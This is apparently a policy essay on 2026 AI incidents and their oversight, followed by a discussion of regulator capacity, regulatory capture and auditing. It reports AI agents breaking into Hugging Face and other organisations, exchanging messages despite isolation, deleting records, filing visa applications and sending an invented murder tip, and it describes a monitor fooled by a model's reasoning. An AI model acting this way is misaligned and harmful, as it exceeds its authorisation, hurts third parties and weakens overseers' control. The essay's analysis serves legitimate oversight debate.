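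Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that they were searching its datasets for answers to the test they were taking, but METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and concluded in August that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. METR also found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

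OpenAI's agents had already used internal software to communicate with one another in May and caused an outage in early July, according to the company's technical report on the incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the report that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

Two days after OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own, Anthropic began searching its records for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its Claude models had breached three organisations. Opus 4.7 took login credentials from one company and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Mythos 5, a more powerful model, published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. An internal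 research model broke into another company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. In all three cases, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake made this untrue.

In July Anthropic described this as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning that the models had mostly done what they were asked under a false belief. It largely withdrew that explanation 41 days later, in its September assessment. For that assessment, staff reran Mythos 5 from points in the original run with the clues changed. Clearer signs that the internet was real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had read the evidence in ways that excused carrying on, and had been willing to do harm to finish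 a task. It also reported that Opus 4.7 had deleted records, which the July post left out, and added a fourth break-in, from January, which its first search had missed.

When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 case in simulation, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models misbehaved in about 30% of runs. Anthropic is cautious about how far simulated results carry over to the real world. It found no sign that any of the models worked together, pursued goals of their own or tried to evade oversight. But one kind of monitor it tested would have missed the original incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the situation as not real.

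In another case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. A badly sealed test environment therefore cannot explain the actions. Google and Meta have also had incidents in testing.

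The cases Anthropic disclosed in October were milder. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says they had "minimal real-world impact". They included the 20 visa applications that Jay Clayton later cited on television. The State Department processed none of them, and *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that, according to a department official, the model had not hacked any system. In a test on 18 July, a Claude model invented a tip about an unsolved murder and sent it to the Philadelphia police, whose spam filter caught it.

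### How long it took anyone to find out

The table shows when each event happened and when the affected party or the public learned of it. If the source gives only a month, the delay is counted from the last day of that month.

| Event | Date | Disclosure | Delay | Who asked questions | Known consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 9–13 July 2026 | By Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI admits responsibility, 21 July | 10 days from entry to OpenAI's admission | A Senate inquiry; METR | OpenAI paused some training |
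| Claude models breach three organisations | Earliest in April 2026 | By Anthropic: to the victims, 27 July; to the public, 30 July | At least 88 days for the earliest | METR, by agreement | Anthropic stopped its cyber tests and paused some training |
| Claude's fourth break-in | January 2026 | By Anthropic, 9 September | At least 221 days | METR, by agreement | Added to METR's investigation |
| Mythos 5 acts without authorisation in a UK test | By early August 2026 | By the UK AI Security Institute, 4 August | Unclear | The institute | Anthropic promised an analysis |
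| Claude submits 20 visa applications | One in May 2026; 19 in August of 2025 or 2026 | By Anthropic: to the State Department, 8 October | At least 130 days for the May application | The White House's Super Intelligence Force | A warning with no stated penalty; Anthropic cut its internal tests off from the live internet |
| Claude sends a false murder tip | 18 July 2026 | By Anthropic: to the police, 7 October | 81 days | Philadelphia police | A public rebuke |

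Even the date of the 19 visa applications is uncertain. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) puts them in August 2025, whereas HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* puts them in August 2026. If PJ Media is right, the State Department did not hear about them for more than 13 months.

OpenAI's admission came fastest, in a case where the victim had caught the intruder itself. Hugging Face announced the attack and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI came forward five days later. When the developer had to discover the incident itself, the delay was usually 80 days or more. Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations by the time of its July disclosure, and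 neither had noticed anything.

Most of Anthropic's delay in reporting incidents came before it discovered them. It identified the three breaches on 24 July and notified the organisations on 27 July. It took 72 days to find the false murder tip and another nine to tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable", according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. OpenAI was much slower to report the Medicare case after discovering it.

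New York's 72-hour reporting period starts only once the developer has found the incident, so in a case like Philadelphia's it could have shortened the 81-day delay by about six days. A duty to monitor tests as they run would have addressed the 72 days before the developer found the incident.

The public also learned of several of these incidents partly by luck. Hugging Face noticed an intruder, which led to OpenAI's admission, and that prompted Anthropic's search. If Hugging Face had missed its intruder, as Anthropic's victims missed theirs, Anthropic might not have started searching when it did. Anthropic has since scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing worse, but it used its own model, Claude, to review the 9.2 million that its first filter flagged. METR has agreed to investigate the four break-ins, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff.

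### The work that companies stopped

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic suspended cyber evaluations and paused the riskier parts of its training for several weeks. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an incident monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, calls Anthropic's pause "a temporary halt in AI training", which makes it sound broader than it was.

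In September OpenAI went further, saying it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools such as software or network access. The Press Trust of India traced the decision to an agent that had got past internet restrictions during training on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government sites over the summer. Reuters then reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

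A company loses money and time when it stops work, so these decisions are better evidence of worry than a speech or an open letter. They also show that a developer can halt training without wrecking its business. But each company decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to start again. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and it did not need a regulator's approval to do so.

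### What has been measured, and what is a forecast

The gravest warnings are about what researchers call an intelligence explosion. If AI systems take over the work of building better AI systems, each generation could arrive sooner than the last, until people can no longer check or correct them. Nobody has observed this, but METR has measured something that would come before it.

Over about 11 weeks between August and October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This acceleration was measured, although on the company's own index. METR inferred that AI had caused most of it, partly because the computing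 power used for training had not grown any faster than before. The public cannot see most of the evidence for that inference.

Staff impressions are even weaker evidence. Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, yet the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Either people overrate the help they get, or faster individual work leads only slowly to better models.

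METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. His reasons are plausible, but a company with something to hide could give the same ones.

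Anthropic does not always use its power to veto or redact outside reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company redacted nothing from their review, though it could have vetoed it. Publication still depended on Anthropic's permission.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automated research. The people who saw the most evidence were therefore worried mainly about future risks.

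Others have built forecasts on METR's figure. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that "a naive extrapolation" puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. He acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could stall. These are serious caveats, because the trend covers about a year at one company and the confidence interval ranges from a modest speed-up to nearly a tripling. But some informed people had guessed too low. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

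A September 2026 paper on the intelligence explosion makes a more guarded forecast. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. The paper's authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Their standing is a reason to take the argument seriously, and Pachocki can see evidence that outsiders cannot, but the forecast is still an extrapolation. Hinton has also briefed Congress on the danger, though the briefing added no new data.

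The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Bengio chaired, reviews existing research on what models can do and how well safeguards work. This makes it more useful for assessing the state of the evidence than for predicting dates. It came out in February, before the summer's break-ins.

### Reasons for doubt

Hundreds of millions of people use frontier models, and none of these models is known to have caused deaths on a large scale. Criminals do misuse them. Anthropic's threat intelligence report of September 2026 describes cyber operations in which suspected state-sponsored groups, profit-seeking criminals and political activists used Claude. These harms are real, but police and security teams dealt with such attackers long before the attackers had help from AI. The lack of a disaster counts against claims that today's models are already catastrophic. It is weaker evidence about the risks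 from much more capable models or unreleased ones.

The best experiment on biological risk was also reassuring. Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without help from AI models. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. If the groups were about the same size, that is four people against five, too few to show a small benefit or harm. But if the models could turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, far more people in the AI group would have completed the tasks.

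The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is poor evidence about the models of December 2026, and no comparable trial of 2026 models has been published. It also did not test how much AI helps a trained biologist, who might be the more dangerous user. It is still good evidence against the claim that chatbots in 2025 had put biological weapons within everyone's reach. Repeating the trial with current models would be one of the cheapest ways to settle part of this argument.

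Some security experts attribute the summer's incidents mainly to ordinary security failures. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos wrote that the Hugging Face breach was "more of a containment story than an attacker story", and that familiar security practices still determine the outcome. He is partly right. Anthropic believes its four break-ins would not have happened if the tests had been sealed off as planned. But OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw, and the UK institute had deliberately opened its test to the internet. Good containment would have prevented much of this, and companies' failure to provide it is a reason for oversight, even if the models are less strange than they seem.

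Other sceptics doubt that current methods will lead to human-level AI at all. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said in September that large language models are "not a viable path" to it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed claims that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached general intelligence. If they are right, the case for an emergency ban on superintelligence is much less urgent. But the intrusion at Hugging Face would still have happened, and an agent that is unreliable and poor at judging what is real may need more supervision than a wise one.

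The most cynical objection is that developers profit from frightening people, because investors like powerful products and a product that might end the world must be powerful. This objection has some force against METR's findings on acceleration, which came out while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* said the sale could be the largest of its kind ever. A claim that a company's models are improving twice as fast is attractive to shareholders, even though it alarms safety researchers. The same article says that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

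The charge of exaggeration doesn't fit the incidents well. Hugging Face discovered its own breach, and the State Department and the Philadelphia police confirmed what Claude had sent them. The companies also tended to play these events down. Anthropic, for example, first blamed operations, then had to concede that its models were at fault. If developers exaggerate, they seem to do so in claims about the future, which nobody can check yet.

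### How much oversight the evidence supports

The observed events are already enough to justify compulsory incident reporting. They also justify requiring developers to monitor agents during tests and keep the records, since most of the delay came from nobody checking. Outsiders should be able to inspect those records without the developer's permission, because Anthropic's first public account of its own break-ins was incomplete and its explanation proved unsound on closer examination. The failures by all the parties involved also justify security standards for test environments and a clear rule about who pays the victims. The case for these measures does not depend on whether or when superintelligence arrives.

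A power to stop developers is harder to justify from the record. As in the Medicare case, the models did their damage during tests, and several had not yet been released, so a power to block releases would have prevented little of it. It would fit better to let a regulator respond to an escape by ordering the developer to suspend that kind of test or training until someone independent had confirmed the repair. OpenAI and Anthropic both suspended such work voluntarily, so it would be difficult for them to call a required suspension unworkable.

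A power to forbid a training run because of what the model might become and a treaty that limits computing power both rest on forecasts. Either could still be sensible, because even a fairly small probability of irreversible harm can justify a burdensome precaution. But supporters should admit that they are asking legislators to act on a prediction. Some evidence that could test the prediction is already in the passages that Anthropic redacted from METR's report. Giving a public body the right to read them would impose little burden and be worthwhile whether or not the prediction is right.

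## Can a regulator keep up with AI developers and stay independent of them?

A public body with the right to read a developer's records would still need staff who understood them and were willing to act on what they found. Regulators fail at this when they lack capacity, when the industry captures them, or when they delegate the checking to the company or someone it pays. These failures reinforce one another, because an agency that can't afford its own engineers has to rely on the industry's, and engineers paid by a company have reasons to agree with it.

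### What three agencies have to work with

The American government tests frontier models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit that the administration now calls the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A company with $70 billion in annual revenue takes in that much every 75 minutes.

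The table compares it with the UK AI Security Institute and the EU's AI Office. The British figures come from Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026). The EU staff number is the Commission's own figure from 2025, before its enforcement powers began.

| | CAISI (US) | AI Security Institute (UK) | AI Office (EU) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Money | $10 million a year | Almost six times as much | Part of the European Commission's budget |
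| Staff | Less than a third of the British number | More than three times CAISI's | More than 125, not all of them working on safety |
| Access to models | By agreement with developers | By agreement with developers | Can demand documents and test a model itself, with access to source code if needed |
| Legal powers over developers | None | None | Fines, and orders to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
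| Parent body | Commerce Department | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | European Commission |

The British institute is the best evidence that a public body can keep up with the developers. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models each list several vulnerabilities found by the institute and none found by CAISI. Going by Transformer's ratio, the institute does this work on a little under $60 million a year, a tiny fraction of what the developers spend. But it still depends on the developers for access, and it can't make them fix anything.

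The comparison may be a little unfair to CAISI. Transformer reports that many people rate its technical staff among the strongest in Washington. The staff include Paul Christiano, who used to lead work at OpenAI on making models do what people intend. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* says CAISI works with companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, and that CAISI's scientists examine models before release. But in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, so outsiders can no longer tell how good they are.

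CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*). In October the White House planned to take over the management of three senior CAISI officials, according to a report by The Information (summarised in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). By 8 November the centre still had no permanent leader and its staff were reporting to the White House (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026)). This brings its experts closer to decision-makers but makes them less independent of the president.

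More money would easily fix some of this, and both parties seem willing to provide it. In June, the House Science Committee passed a bill to put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). FedScoop says the vote was unanimous. The bill provides $20 million a year, though its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. He proposed that amount in committee, then withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say exactly what the work would cost. The senior Democrat on the committee said she would have supported the amendment.

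Hiring is harder. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the same committee that people who can test these models could easily earn more in the private sector, and he wants to recruit them for "tours of duty". This would bring in current knowledge, but it would also staff the agency with people who expect to return to the companies they are testing.

More money would not give CAISI any authority. CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before the administration imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable in June, and Transformer found little sign that the results affected the decision. The AI Office has the legal powers that the other two lack, but it has held them only since 2 August 2026, and there is not yet much of a record to judge it by.

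### How an industry could come to own its regulator

The classic account of regulatory capture is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), by the University of Chicago economist George Stigler. His main claim was that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit.

Stigler begins with the state's power to coerce people, which no company has. The state can tax people, forbid them to trade or compel them to. An industry that could direct this power would gain a great deal, so he expects every industry to want it. He says an industry might ask for subsidies, barriers against new competitors, restrictions on rival products, or price controls. He thinks barriers are usually worth more than subsidies, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it.

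He then explains why voters tolerate this, using the example of the quotas that limited oil imports at the time. The quotas cost Americans at least $5 billion a year, or about $25 per person. Few people would study oil policy to save $25, and those who did could not vote on the quotas separately, because elections are infrequent and decide many issues at once. The refiners, however, had enough at stake to follow the policy in detail.

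The refiners were also easier to organise. Stigler took this argument from the economist Mancur Olson, as ProMarket (2021) explains. Lobbying helps a whole industry, so each company is tempted to let the others pay for it, but a small group can overcome that temptation more easily than millions of consumers can. The industry then offers politicians the votes and resources a party needs. A representative who turns down ten large industries will face ten efforts to replace him with somebody more obliging, and the public he protected will barely notice. Stigler concludes that lecturing regulators about their duty is useless, and that changing their behaviour requires changing what they are rewarded for.

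His evidence is mixed. The most vivid example is trucking, which was taking business from the railways in the 1930s. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the states, weight limits were stricter where railway journeys were short, which is where trucks threatened the railways most. His figures on occupational licensing are much weaker, and he admitted that more than half of those estimates were not statistically significant.

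Frontier AI fits Stigler's theory of regulatory capture in some respects, since a handful of companies have an enormous amount at stake and can organise easily. The theory fits the public less well. Stigler thought democracies usually act on what majorities want strongly, and capture works best on matters that people hardly notice. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, the Associated Press reported, though a poll like this doesn't show how strongly they feel.

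In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball agrees that a central AI regulator would be at risk of capture, but he doubts that technology companies would be the only ones trying to capture it. Schools, hospitals, lawyers and media companies stand to lose business to AI, and they could press a regulator to protect them from it. He also notes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. If he is right, capture could make an AI regulator too strict rather than too lenient.

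### Influence is not proof of capture

Claims of regulatory capture are much more common than good evidence for it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that observers see a regulator fail, notice that its officials were friendly with the industry, and conclude that it was captured. They compare this to convicting a son of murdering his father because the two argued a few days earlier. The argument is a reason to investigate the son, but it doesn't prove that he is guilty.

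They define capture as a process by which regulation is repeatedly turned away from the public interest and towards the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges it should therefore do three things:

- say what the public interest is, in terms specific enough that somebody could show the claim to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted;
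- show that the industry meant this to happen and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

It is not enough that an industry gained. Every regulation leaves somebody better off, so a search for winners always succeeds.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, industry influence makes a regulator less useful, but the public is still better off than it would be with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would do better to abolish the rules or replace the agency. They think weak capture is fairly common. Getting rid of a weakly captured agency would leave the public worse off, though people often use capture as an argument for deregulation.

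The amendments to California's SB 53 show how much work it takes to prove capture under Carpenter and Moss's standard. The bill lost most of its maximum penalty and some of its public disclosure before it became law. Those changes are easy to document. An accuser would still have to argue that they harmed the public, when confidentiality can also make reports more frank, and show that AI companies brought them about. Much of the evidence of the companies' influence would be in private meetings. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard may miss some real capture, but they think false accusations are the more common mistake.

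A legislature designing a new agency can protect its independence from AI developers before there is proof that they have compromised it, just as a bank requires two signatures on a large payment without waiting for proof of theft. It is reasonable for historians to require such proof before concluding that a regulator lost its independence.

### The evidence on AI policy

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the most careful study of regulatory capture in AI, though also one of the smallest. The researchers interviewed 17 policy experts in January and February 2024, including a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, think tank and advocacy staff, a group of grantmakers, and four experts in Britain or the EU. They did not approach anyone then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose models. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes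 and covered what AI regulation should achieve, what the industry wanted from it, and which channels of influence mattered most.

| Channel | What it means | Interviews, out of 17 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting | Deciding which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding research, or providing the computing power for it | 10 |
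| Information management | Withholding facts, or releasing only flattering ones | 9 |
| Status | Officials defer to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Shaping news coverage | 7 |

Most of the experts worried about weak regulation, or none. Only three discussed companies using the rules to hold back competitors, the kind of capture that Stigler had in mind and that critics of AI regulation mention most. One of the three said such barriers hardly matter when a training run already costs billions of dollars.

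Most interviewees also did not think US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured, and Wei and colleagues warn readers not to conclude that it has. They could hardly have tested the claim, because the interviews produced 14 different goals for AI regulation, and capture is hard to diagnose when people disagree about what the public interest is.

The counts have other limits. They record how many interviews treated a channel as important, not how much it changed policy. The interviewer showed people a list of channels, which may have prompted some answers. The sample was not random, and the interviews took place before the United States, Britain or the EU was enforcing any rules on general-purpose AI. The experts therefore said relatively little about enforcement, although many older regulators went wrong there.

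A larger study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), is bolder and less convincing. It lists 27 mechanisms of capture and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters. Efforts to shape public debate were among the most frequent, and companies often argued that regulation stifles innovation or harms the national interest. Some of Wei's interviewees had heard companies make much the same argument to officials in private, saying that rules would lose the race with China.

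Birhane and colleagues call capture an emergency, though they say they did not set out to measure how much of it occurs. Another of their most common categories covers companies breaking or stretching laws on copyright, privacy, competition and labour. A company that breaks a law may just expect to get away with it, without having captured anyone. The study is a useful catalogue of what companies do and how they defend it, but it does not show that the companies changed policy.

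In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested the suspicion that companies overwhelm officials with technical material. They collected the responses to 40 requests for comment on AI from ten US federal agencies, removed very short responses and mass campaigns, and traced the sources cited in the remaining 2,664. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups. Universities, governments and civil society organisations cited significantly more research and law.

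This is mildly reassuring about the public part of the process, but it doesn't cover dinners and private meetings, where Wei's experts thought much of the influence lay. Commenters can also cite less evidence without having less influence. Tran and colleagues refer to earlier research on US rulemaking that found well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules.

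None of these studies meets Carpenter and Moss's test for showing that companies have captured an AI regulator, partly because the United States has hardly had one. The studies do give good reason to think that AI companies have unusual access to officials and control much of the information that officials need.

### Boeing, the Gulf of Mexico and Fukushima

Official inquiries into older industries are more revealing, because investigators could demand documents after a disaster.

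Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In each case, flight software reacted to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees who acted as its representatives. The FAA had once appointed these representatives and they had reported to it, but by the time of the MAX, Boeing chose them and they reported to Boeing managers.

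The House Transportation Committee's majority staff reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated, a delay that could be catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew this and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had perceived undue pressure. The staff also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour.

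A panel appointed by the Transportation Secretary defended delegation, concluding in January 2020 that the certification system was effective, and American airlines had an excellent safety record under it. Congress kept the system but added safeguards in December 2020. The law requires the FAA to approve each representative that a manufacturer selects and forbids managers to interfere with the representatives' work.

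The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing eleven workers. The regulator, the Minerals Management Service, became a well-known example of regulatory capture. The Interior Department's inspector general found that officials had taken gifts from oil companies, and that one inspector had examined a company's platforms while negotiating for a job there. The usual account, repeated in Third Bit's blog post *Regulatory Capture* (2026), is that officials took gifts and rubber-stamped inspection reports, but investigators could not confirm a story that companies had filled in their own inspection forms.

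The presidential commission on the spill, which reported in January 2011, gave more weight to ordinary causes. The agency collected billions of dollars in royalties from the companies whose safety it oversaw, so strict inspections could reduce its revenue. Its staff lacked the training and money to understand deep-water drilling. It had also borrowed many of its safety standards from the American Petroleum Institute, which set standards for the industry and was also its main lobbyist.

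Of the three regulators, Japan's comes closest to meeting the test for capture, because there is evidence of intent as well as benefit. After the tsunami of March 2011 wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, a commission appointed by Japan's parliament blamed the accident on collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, Tepco. Its 2012 report found that Tepco and the nuclear safety agency had both known since 2006 that a large tsunami could cut off all power to the plant. The agency knew that Tepco had done nothing about the risk but did not order it to act. The commission also found that Tepco had resisted new safety rules through the electricity companies' federation, because the rules might interrupt its operations and weaken its position in lawsuits.

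Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power until 2012, when Japan replaced it with an independent authority. The United States separated the collection of oil royalties from safety inspection. Governments have not applied either lesson to AI. CAISI, the UK institute and the AI Office are all part of bodies whose job includes helping their country or region succeed in AI. Combining promotion with testing saves money and keeps the experts together, but a strict finding then embarrasses the tester's own superiors.

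### Who picks the auditor

Private auditing is supposed to avoid some of these problems by putting an outsider between the company and the state. The auditor's independence depends on who chooses it, who pays it and who can dismiss it.

Under the Accord, the developer does all three. The Accord requires the auditor to be independent, but it does not stop a developer from replacing one it finds too strict. The auditor does report to a committee of the board, so its findings go beyond the managers whose work it criticises. But unlike the Boeing representatives, who could have warned the FAA, an Accord auditor has no public authority to turn to. Crowell & Moring reports that the signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they will work through an industry body. The presidential commission criticised the oil regulator for relying on a similar arrangement.

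California's SB 813 and AB 1405 are better on one point, because the state will decide who may act as an auditor or hold the state's higher credential. The ban on auditors with conflicting interests should exclude the worst cases, but the laws leave in place the most obvious conflict of interest, which is the fee. Developers will still choose among the approved auditors and pay them, and hiring one is voluntary, so an auditor who wants repeat business still has a reason to be agreeable.

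A field experiment suggests that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked greatly affects how honestly they report. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less.

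The same design would suit AI auditing fairly well. A regulator could collect a fee from each developer and assign it an auditor from an approved list, which California will already have. The developer could dismiss the auditor only with the regulator's consent, and the auditor would send its report to the regulator and the developer at the same time.

Frontier models are harder to measure than smokestacks, however. Gujarat had many auditors and a clear numerical limit, whereas few organisations can evaluate a frontier model and there is no agreed standard for it to meet. Assigning auditors at random would do less to protect their independence if there were only three firms to choose from. The auditors would also need the developer's help to understand its systems, and they go to the same conferences as its staff, which one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees saw as a channel of influence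 in itself. Someone would have to recheck the auditors' work, as in Gujarat, and the obvious candidate is a public institute with its own engineers. Private auditing therefore reduces the need for regulatory capacity but does not remove it.

### What a fine is worth

Even a capable and independent regulator has to deter developers from breaking the rules. A simple calculation shows how deterrence depends on the chance of catching violations. The figures are illustrative because nobody has measured how often a regulator would detect a violation by a frontier developer.

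Suppose a developer with an annual turnover of $70 billion is thinking of concealing a serious incident from the European Commission. The largest possible fine is 3% of turnover, or $2.1 billion. If the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the Commission will find out and fine it the full amount, the expected fine is $210 million, or about one day's turnover.

| Chance of detection and a full fine | Expected cost | Equivalent in revenue |
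| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | $21 million | Under 3 hours |
| 10% | $210 million | 1.1 days |
| 30% | $630 million | 3.3 days |
| 50% | $1.05 billion | 5.5 days |
| 100% | $2.1 billion | 11 days |

Whether this deters a company depends on what it gains by breaking the rule. If reporting the incident would delay a new model and cost $300 million in profit, concealing it would gain the company $90 million on average at a 10% chance of detection, but lose it $120 million at 20%. The break-even point is about 14%. Doubling the chance of detection raises the expected fine as much as doubling the fine itself, so in this example spending money on inspectors would do as much as changing the law. With California's maximum of $1 million for a single violation, the expected fine at a 10% chance of detection is $100,000, or about 45 seconds of revenue. Under the Accord, the company would pay no fine even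 if it were certain to be caught.

This calculation leaves out several factors. Regulators seldom impose the maximum fine, and a company can appeal for years, so the expected fine is smaller than calculated. But discovery could also lead to lawsuits, lost customers, an order to withdraw the model and the dismissal of the executives responsible. An executive may fear losing his job more than he fears his company losing 11 days of revenue. Some companies also behave better than the calculation predicts. OpenAI, for example, told Australia about the Medicare breach when no law required it to.

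The calculation also assumes that the company knows about its violation and chooses to hide it. In most of the cases from 2026, the developer had not noticed what its agents had done. A fine for failing to report can make this worse, because a developer that must report whatever it finds has a reason not to look hard. The penalty would therefore also have to cover failure to monitor. Proving such a failure takes inspectors who can tell from a company's logs whether anyone was really monitoring the agents.

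## Does presidential control make oversight unreliable, or turn it into a weapon?

Even if federal inspectors can read a developer's logs, they ultimately answer to the president. Oversight can therefore lapse when a new president takes office or the current one changes his mind, because the government may drop the rules or stop enforcing them. Officials can also abuse oversight to punish a developer that has annoyed the White House or spare one that has pleased it.

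Protecting against either inaction or abuse can make the other worse. A regulator with broad powers and few procedures can move quickly to deal with a dangerous model or to settle a grudge. Court approval and voting rules make abuse harder but give a reluctant government more excuses for doing nothing.

### How often federal policy has changed

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (a threshold California later adopted) and to share their safety test results. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but never finished it. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office,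 which ended the federal duty to report.

Biden's officials had also placed export controls on model weights, the billions of numbers that make a model work. In May 2025 Commerce announced that it would rescind that rule, saying it would have stifled innovation and burdened companies (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, 2026).

Trump then changed his own policy. Within two weeks of his June 2026 order on voluntary testing, his Commerce Department forced Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two models. By the end of September, the White House had turned to self-policing under the Accord.

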